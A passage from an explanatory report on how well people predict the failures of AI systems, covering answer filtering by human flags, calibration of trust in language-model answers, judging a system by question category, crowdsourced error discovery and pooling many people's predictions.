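Researchers can also run current AI systems through the experiment and compare their responses with the participants'. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on ten online behavioural experiments, found that agents can complete an experiment without reproducing the patterns typical of human responses. For failure prediction, however, nobody yet has reliable data on these patterns from people known to have worked alone.

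Researchers could check for outside help by comparing the online participants with a supervised group, like the participants in Alipour and colleagues' study. Chandrasekaran and colleagues considered it prohibitive to supervise all 415 of their participants, but supervising a few dozen people on the same task would be feasible. If the online group did clearly better, or its responses followed a different pattern, the researchers would have reason to suspect outside help.

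## Can human predictions serve as a check on reliability?

People's predictions of failure are a poor filter for single answers, but they can help developers decide what to test, and they show where people will trust a system too much. Withholding the answers that people flag works only if they can tell which individual answers are wrong. Deciding which kinds of question a system may be used for only requires knowing how well it does on each kind. Measuring the gap between expected and actual performance requires no skill at prediction, because the aim is to measure people's mistakes.

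### Withholding the answers that people flag

Imagine a service that shows users all of Vicki's answers except those that a person has flagged. Let c be the base rate, h the detection rate and f the false-flag rate. Then

share of flags that are right = (1 − c)h / [(1 − c)h + cf]

accuracy of the answers shown = c(1 − f) / [c(1 − f) + (1 − c)(1 − h)].

For newcomers, c is 61.5%, and the rates worked out earlier from Chandrasekaran and colleagues' figures are h = 29.8% and f = 21.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, newcomers would flag about 245, of which 115 (46.7%) would be wrong, compared with 38.5% of all answers. The service would show the other 755, of which 484 would be right, so accuracy would rise from 61.5% to only 64.2%. If every flagged answer had been wrong, accuracy would have risen to 81.5%.

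Flagging more answers would not help much. If newcomers' impressions of difficulty follow bell curves, they would have to flag about four in five answers to bring the accuracy of the rest to 70%.

Practised people do much better. They predicted 75.75% of outcomes correctly at a base rate of 58.29%, but their detection rate is unknown. If they were equally good on Vicki's right and wrong answers, h is 75.75% and f is 24.25%. Out of 1,000 answers, 583 would be right and 417 wrong. These people would flag 316 of the wrong answers and 141 of the right ones, or about 46% of all answers. Of the 543 answers they didn't flag, 442, or about 81%, would be right.

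That result depends heavily on the assumption. If the practised workers' only mistakes were failing to flag wrong answers, the service would withhold 17% of the answers and 71% of the rest would be correct. If their only mistakes were flagging correct answers, it would withhold 66% and all the rest would be correct. Some of the benefit could also come from workers who had learned that Vicki usually gets their question wrong and so flagged nearly every image.

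If a system were right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong. Newcomers with the same two rates would flag 15 of those errors (50 × 0.298) and 202 of the 950 right answers (950 × 0.213), so only 15 of 217 flags, or about 7%, would mark errors. The rates would probably change, though. People might flag fewer answers if they knew how accurate the system was, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

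| | Newcomers, Vicki | Practised, Vicki | Newcomers, 95% system | Practised, 95% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 24.5% | 45.7% | 21.7% | 26.8% |
| Withheld answers that were wrong | 46.7% | 69.1% | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| Accuracy before withholding | 61.5% | 58.3% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the answers shown | 64.2% | 81.4% | 95.5% | 98.3% |
| Right answers lost per error stopped | 1.1 | 0.4 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

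The last row shows how many right answers the filter removes for each wrong one. With the 95% system, acting on newcomers' flags is worthwhile only if one wrong answer does more harm than losing 13.6 right ones. That could be true when the question is whether a mushroom is edible, but is unlikely to be when it is what colour an umbrella is. Filtering by practised people would cut the errors shown from 5% to 1.7%, but it would also remove more than a quarter of the answers.

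The same thing happens when people try to detect rare lies. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports on players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, who judged whether messages were lies. They judged 91.4% of messages correctly, but would have been correct on 94.9% if they had trusted every message. Acting on their suspicions was better than trusting every message only if believing a lie was more than six times as harmful as making a false accusation.

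Withholding doubtful answers means losing many valid ones, even with a better predictor. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that a language model that withholds the answers it is least confident about must discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. According to the paper, such confidence signals have an AUROC of 0.70–0.85 for factual questions, compared with about 0.57 for the newcomers.

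The filter also makes sense only for questions the person can't answer, like the birdwatcher's, and none of the rates above come from such questions.

### Does it help to see the answer first?

People who can check an answer do far better by judging it after they see it than by predicting beforehand whether it will be correct. Seeing the answer seems to help very little when people can't check it.

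*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with text questions. Each of the 301 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two of the three sets of models and questions used multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, which most participants could not answer themselves. The third used short trivia questions, which participants were told not to look up.

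The table shows how well participants told right answers from wrong ones after seeing the models' ordinary explanations, and how well the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers separated the two.

| Model and questions | People's AUROC | Model's own AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

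People who had both the answer and an explanation were therefore only slightly better than the newcomers who had neither when they predicted Vicki's failures. The tasks differ too much to compare closely, but the extra information made strikingly little difference. Trained programs, by contrast, predict a language model's errors considerably better when given its answer.

The researchers' university summarised the study as showing that people consistently overestimate how reliable such answers are (UC Irvine, 2025). But the paper gives overconfidence as the main reason for people's poor estimates only for the multiple-choice questions. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so questions the models were unsure about were over-represented. The models got only 50–63% of the chosen questions right, so people with a fair idea of the models' usual accuracy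 could still have been too optimistic here.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the model's answer and its stated confidence. Predicting beforehand avoids this problem, because people who haven't seen the answer can't be swayed by its wording.

People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's real confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two matched. In this subset, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

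Even then, participants who also had to answer the questions themselves did not choose better answers. They chose the model's answer in 82% of multiple-choice responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A person may correctly sense that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one.

### Deciding which kinds of question to allow

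A hospital or a museum could use a system for some kinds of question and not for others, without anyone predicting individual errors. Judging a system by kind of question looks easier than predicting each answer, because one belief such as "it is bad at counting" applies to thousands of images, and a lucky success or an odd failure matters less when many items are averaged. By the rough estimate made earlier, trusting Vicki only on yes/no questions would give a balanced accuracy of about 65%, compared with 54% for the newcomers. This also suggests that knowing which kinds of question a system answers well helps a good deal.

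But people have to know which categories of question the system answers well. The newcomers expected Vicki to do well on counting, where it did worst. A wrong belief about a category does more harm than a wrong guess about a single image. A museum that also expected Vicki to count well would have relied on it for counting questions.

People also find it hard to correct such beliefs. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports an experiment in which 203 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of an AI or another person. Without feedback, they estimated that the AI scored an average of 3.0 points higher than they did, and another person only 0.8 points higher.

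Workers who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. They learned the AI's overall level better than its strengths and weaknesses. When a weak AI scored below what they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, which they had been underestimating on average. After all 16 sets, their estimates for the four topics were still too close together. They expected an AI's abilities to vary less between topics than a person's, although the experimenters had matched the AI and the person on each topic.

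These workers would have done better to keep a written tally of the AI's scores than to rely on intuition. By the end, each had seen its scores on 48 questions per topic. If the AI is right half the time on a topic, a tally of 48 answers estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is less than one question in a set of 12.

The ranking experiment by Alipour and colleagues is more encouraging, because people learned to rank the system's strengths well, but they saw its answers on every trial. So when people have a record of a system's results, their knowledge of which categories it handles well is more dependable than their predictions about individual items, but without a record it can be just as mistaken.

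### From people's hunches to tested weaknesses

People can still contribute by deciding what to count. Scores for "yes/no" and "number" questions can't show that a system fails on reflections or half-hidden objects. The human annotations of pose, size and lighting in *ImageNet-X* (2023) help identify such specific weaknesses, but the researchers chose the factors in advance.

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, let crowd workers suggest the factors themselves. They tested a system that decided whether people in photographs were wearing glasses and was right more than 99% of the time. They showed Mechanical Turk workers images it had got wrong and asked why it might have failed. The workers wrote 163 short reports. In one, a worker suggested that the system might have failed because the glasses were rimless and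 reflective.

A program called Deblinder then picked out recurring phrases in the reports and placed related ones close together on a map. Ten people with experience building AI systems used it to look for patterns.

| Suspected weakness | Developers who proposed it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Eyes covered | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
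| Face turned sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Glasses in an odd position | 1 |

The workers knew that the system had failed on every image, so they were explaining errors rather than predicting them. Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons why the workers' reports also could not establish a weakness. First, twenty reports about clear frames don't show that clear frames are a problem, because the system may get most other images with clear frames right. Second, the stated reason may be wrong. Perhaps the system failed because the people with clear frames all wore their glasses low on the nose.

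Developers therefore tested their suspicions on data. They could find new photographs that fitted the description and see how often the system failed on them. They could also edit a photograph, for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the output changed.

The researchers then retrained the system with 673 extra images, most of which showed the most common suspected weaknesses. For comparison, they retrained it with 644 extra images of people with and without glasses that were not chosen to show those weaknesses. The first set improved test performance more than the second at almost every training set size, although the advantage shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that at least some of the suspected weaknesses were real. The result doesn't confirm each weakness separately, and the retraining experiment covered only one kind of system.

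Developers could similarly use predictions made beforehand to decide which items to check first. A false flag would then waste one check instead of losing one answer. With the 95% system above, checking items at random would find one error per 20 checks. Checking items flagged by newcomers would find one per 15 or so, and checking items flagged by practised people would find about one per seven. Newcomers' flags would therefore save few checks, but practised people's flags would save many if their skill carries over to a better system.

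People may do even better when they can search for errors. Cabrera and colleagues cite an earlier project, Beat the Machine, in which people quickly found websites that a hate-speech detector misclassified with high confidence. Someone searching for errors needs only a few good ideas and doesn't have to predict every item correctly.

### Does it help to ask many people?

Groups often judge better than their members. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) cites Condorcet and Galton for the long-standing finding that the combined estimates of many lay people are often more accurate than an individual expert's. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes partly cancel, but mistakes that everyone makes remain however many people take part.

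Suppose each person's impression of difficulty separates Vicki's errors from its right answers by d standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between two people's impressions of the same item once the outcome is known. Averaging n people's impressions gives a separation of

dₙ = d / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ρ is zero, the group's d grows without limit as more people join. Otherwise, it can't exceed d/√ρ, where d is the value for one person. The table shows the resulting AUROC if each person has the newcomers' d of 0.27. The correlations are assumptions, because nobody has published the actual value.

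| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The correlation is unlikely to be near zero, because people seem to judge an item by how hard it would be for them, and mostly the same pictures look easy to everyone. If so, asking ten people would provide most of the benefit.

A shared bias such as optimism causes a different problem, which depends on how the predictions are combined. If 11 newcomers judged independently, each with a 29.8% chance of flagging any error and a 21.3% chance of flagging any right answer, a majority vote would flag fewer than 8% of the errors, because six of them would rarely flag the same item. Most of the group's flags would be right, but it would miss far more errors than one person does. If three flags were enough to mark an answer as wrong, the group would catch 68%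 of the errors and flag 43% of the right answers, for a balanced accuracy of 63%. Adding people does not correct for optimism, but someone who knows how often the system fails can correct for it by requiring fewer flags.

No study appears to have directly tested pooled predictions of failure. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and Firestone's experiments, in which people guessed the label a machine had given to meaningless patterns. When the alternative was a random label, individual choices matched the machine's 74% of the time, but the majority choice matched on 94% of the images. In the experiment with patterns like television static, which used only eight images, individual choices matched on 29% of trials, but the most popular choice matched on 75% of the images.

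The experiment with the machine's first and second choices shows that pooling people's choices stops helping when most people make the same mistake. Single choices were right 61.6% of the time, and majorities were right on 71% of the images. If people had had the same 61.6% chance on every image, a majority of 200 people would have been right on nearly all of them. Predicting failures would probably be harder for a crowd, because an obvious correct answer can make everyone optimistic about the machine, and the patterns in this experiment had no obvious answer.

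Chandrasekaran and colleagues collected 25 responses to each pair in the first knowledge-prediction experiment. Those responses could show how often the most popular guess matched Vicki's answer, but they report only the average for individual responses.

Researchers who pool people's predictions should collect them independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research in which seeing other people's predictions made opinions more alike and the combined forecast worse. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* analyses a large forecasting tournament and finds that members of the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no more errors than others did, after allowing for the difficulty of the questions. People may not have joined teams at random, so the link between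 team membership and shared errors might have another cause. Still, practising on the same examples may reduce the independence of people's predictions less than discussing the answers or privately asking the same chatbot would.

### The gap between expectation and performance

Newcomers' predictions also show how much people would trust Vicki if nobody warned them. Newcomers overestimated its success rate by about 14 points. This is risky because people who expect a right answer have little reason to check it.

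The overall gap understates the problem because it subtracts the 13.09% of items on which newcomers wrongly expected failure from the 27.03% on which they wrongly expected success. The 27.03% is the better warning because it counts the errors that would surprise people. Developers should also calculate it for each kind of question, so that misplaced trust in the system's counting isn't hidden by needless doubt about its other abilities.

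If people give probabilities, researchers can sort the estimates into ranges, such as 80–90%, and compare the average estimate in each range with the share of those answers that were right. Steyvers and colleagues used the standard summary, called expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (number of estimates in the range / total number of estimates) × |average estimate − share right|.

A score of zero means that people's estimates match actual accuracy on average. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so the score needs to be read alongside a plain comparison of expected and actual accuracy. A low score also doesn't mean that people can spot errors, because someone who answered 61.52% for every item in the first Vicki experiment would score zero.

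A public game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), gives a rough idea of how wrong confident predictions can be. Players stated the probability that GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. A player who gives probability p to what happens scores −ln p, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. One results page lists the average score of other players on each of 28 questions. The average was worse than 0.69 on 26 of them, and the mean over all 28 was 1.40, about the same as giving the true outcome a 25% chance every time.

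The players may still have known something. The scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a few overconfident players can lower the average a lot, and the questions were meant to reveal surprising abilities and weaknesses. Carlini also warns that the game concerns GPT-4 as it was at launch. But the players would have scored better by admitting that they didn't know, and anyone who relies on a system because they feel sure about it would also do better to admit this.

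### How good is the case for asking people?

The best argument for human predictions is that they are cheap and need no access to the system. At the 3.4 cents per response that Chandrasekaran and colleagues paid in 2018, 1,000 predictions would cost $34 before platform fees. People need only the image and the question, so they can predict how a system will do even if its owner reveals nothing about how it works. Folke and colleagues write that human oversight can make up for a classifier's weaknesses only if people understand the classifier well enough to predict when it is likely to err.

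How often people get a question wrong can also be a good guide to whether current models will fail on it, at least for some text questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with language models on 160 reasoning problems. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved. These figures measure how well people did, not how hard they thought the problems were, and a person who makes the same mistake as a model may feel perfectly confident. The scientists in Sehwag and colleagues' study gave ratings that tracked the models' accuracy, but they were experts judging questions in their own fields.

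However, people are worst at predicting errors on easy-looking images, where a check would be most useful. Users are least likely to catch these errors, and newcomers miss most of them too. People also make different mistakes from machines, as *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* found for image classifiers. Practice helps, but people have to repeat it when the system changes. Automatic predictors can score every item, whereas people get tired.

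The low price of human predictions is also misleading, because developers still have to run the system on a sample of questions and mark its answers to find out whether people's flags are any good, or how large the gap is between expectation and performance. Once they have done that, they know the system's accuracy on each kind of question and no longer need people to guess it. However, the marked answers don't show which failures would surprise users. To learn that, developers have to ask people, preferably the system's intended users rather than workers on a crowdsourcing platform.
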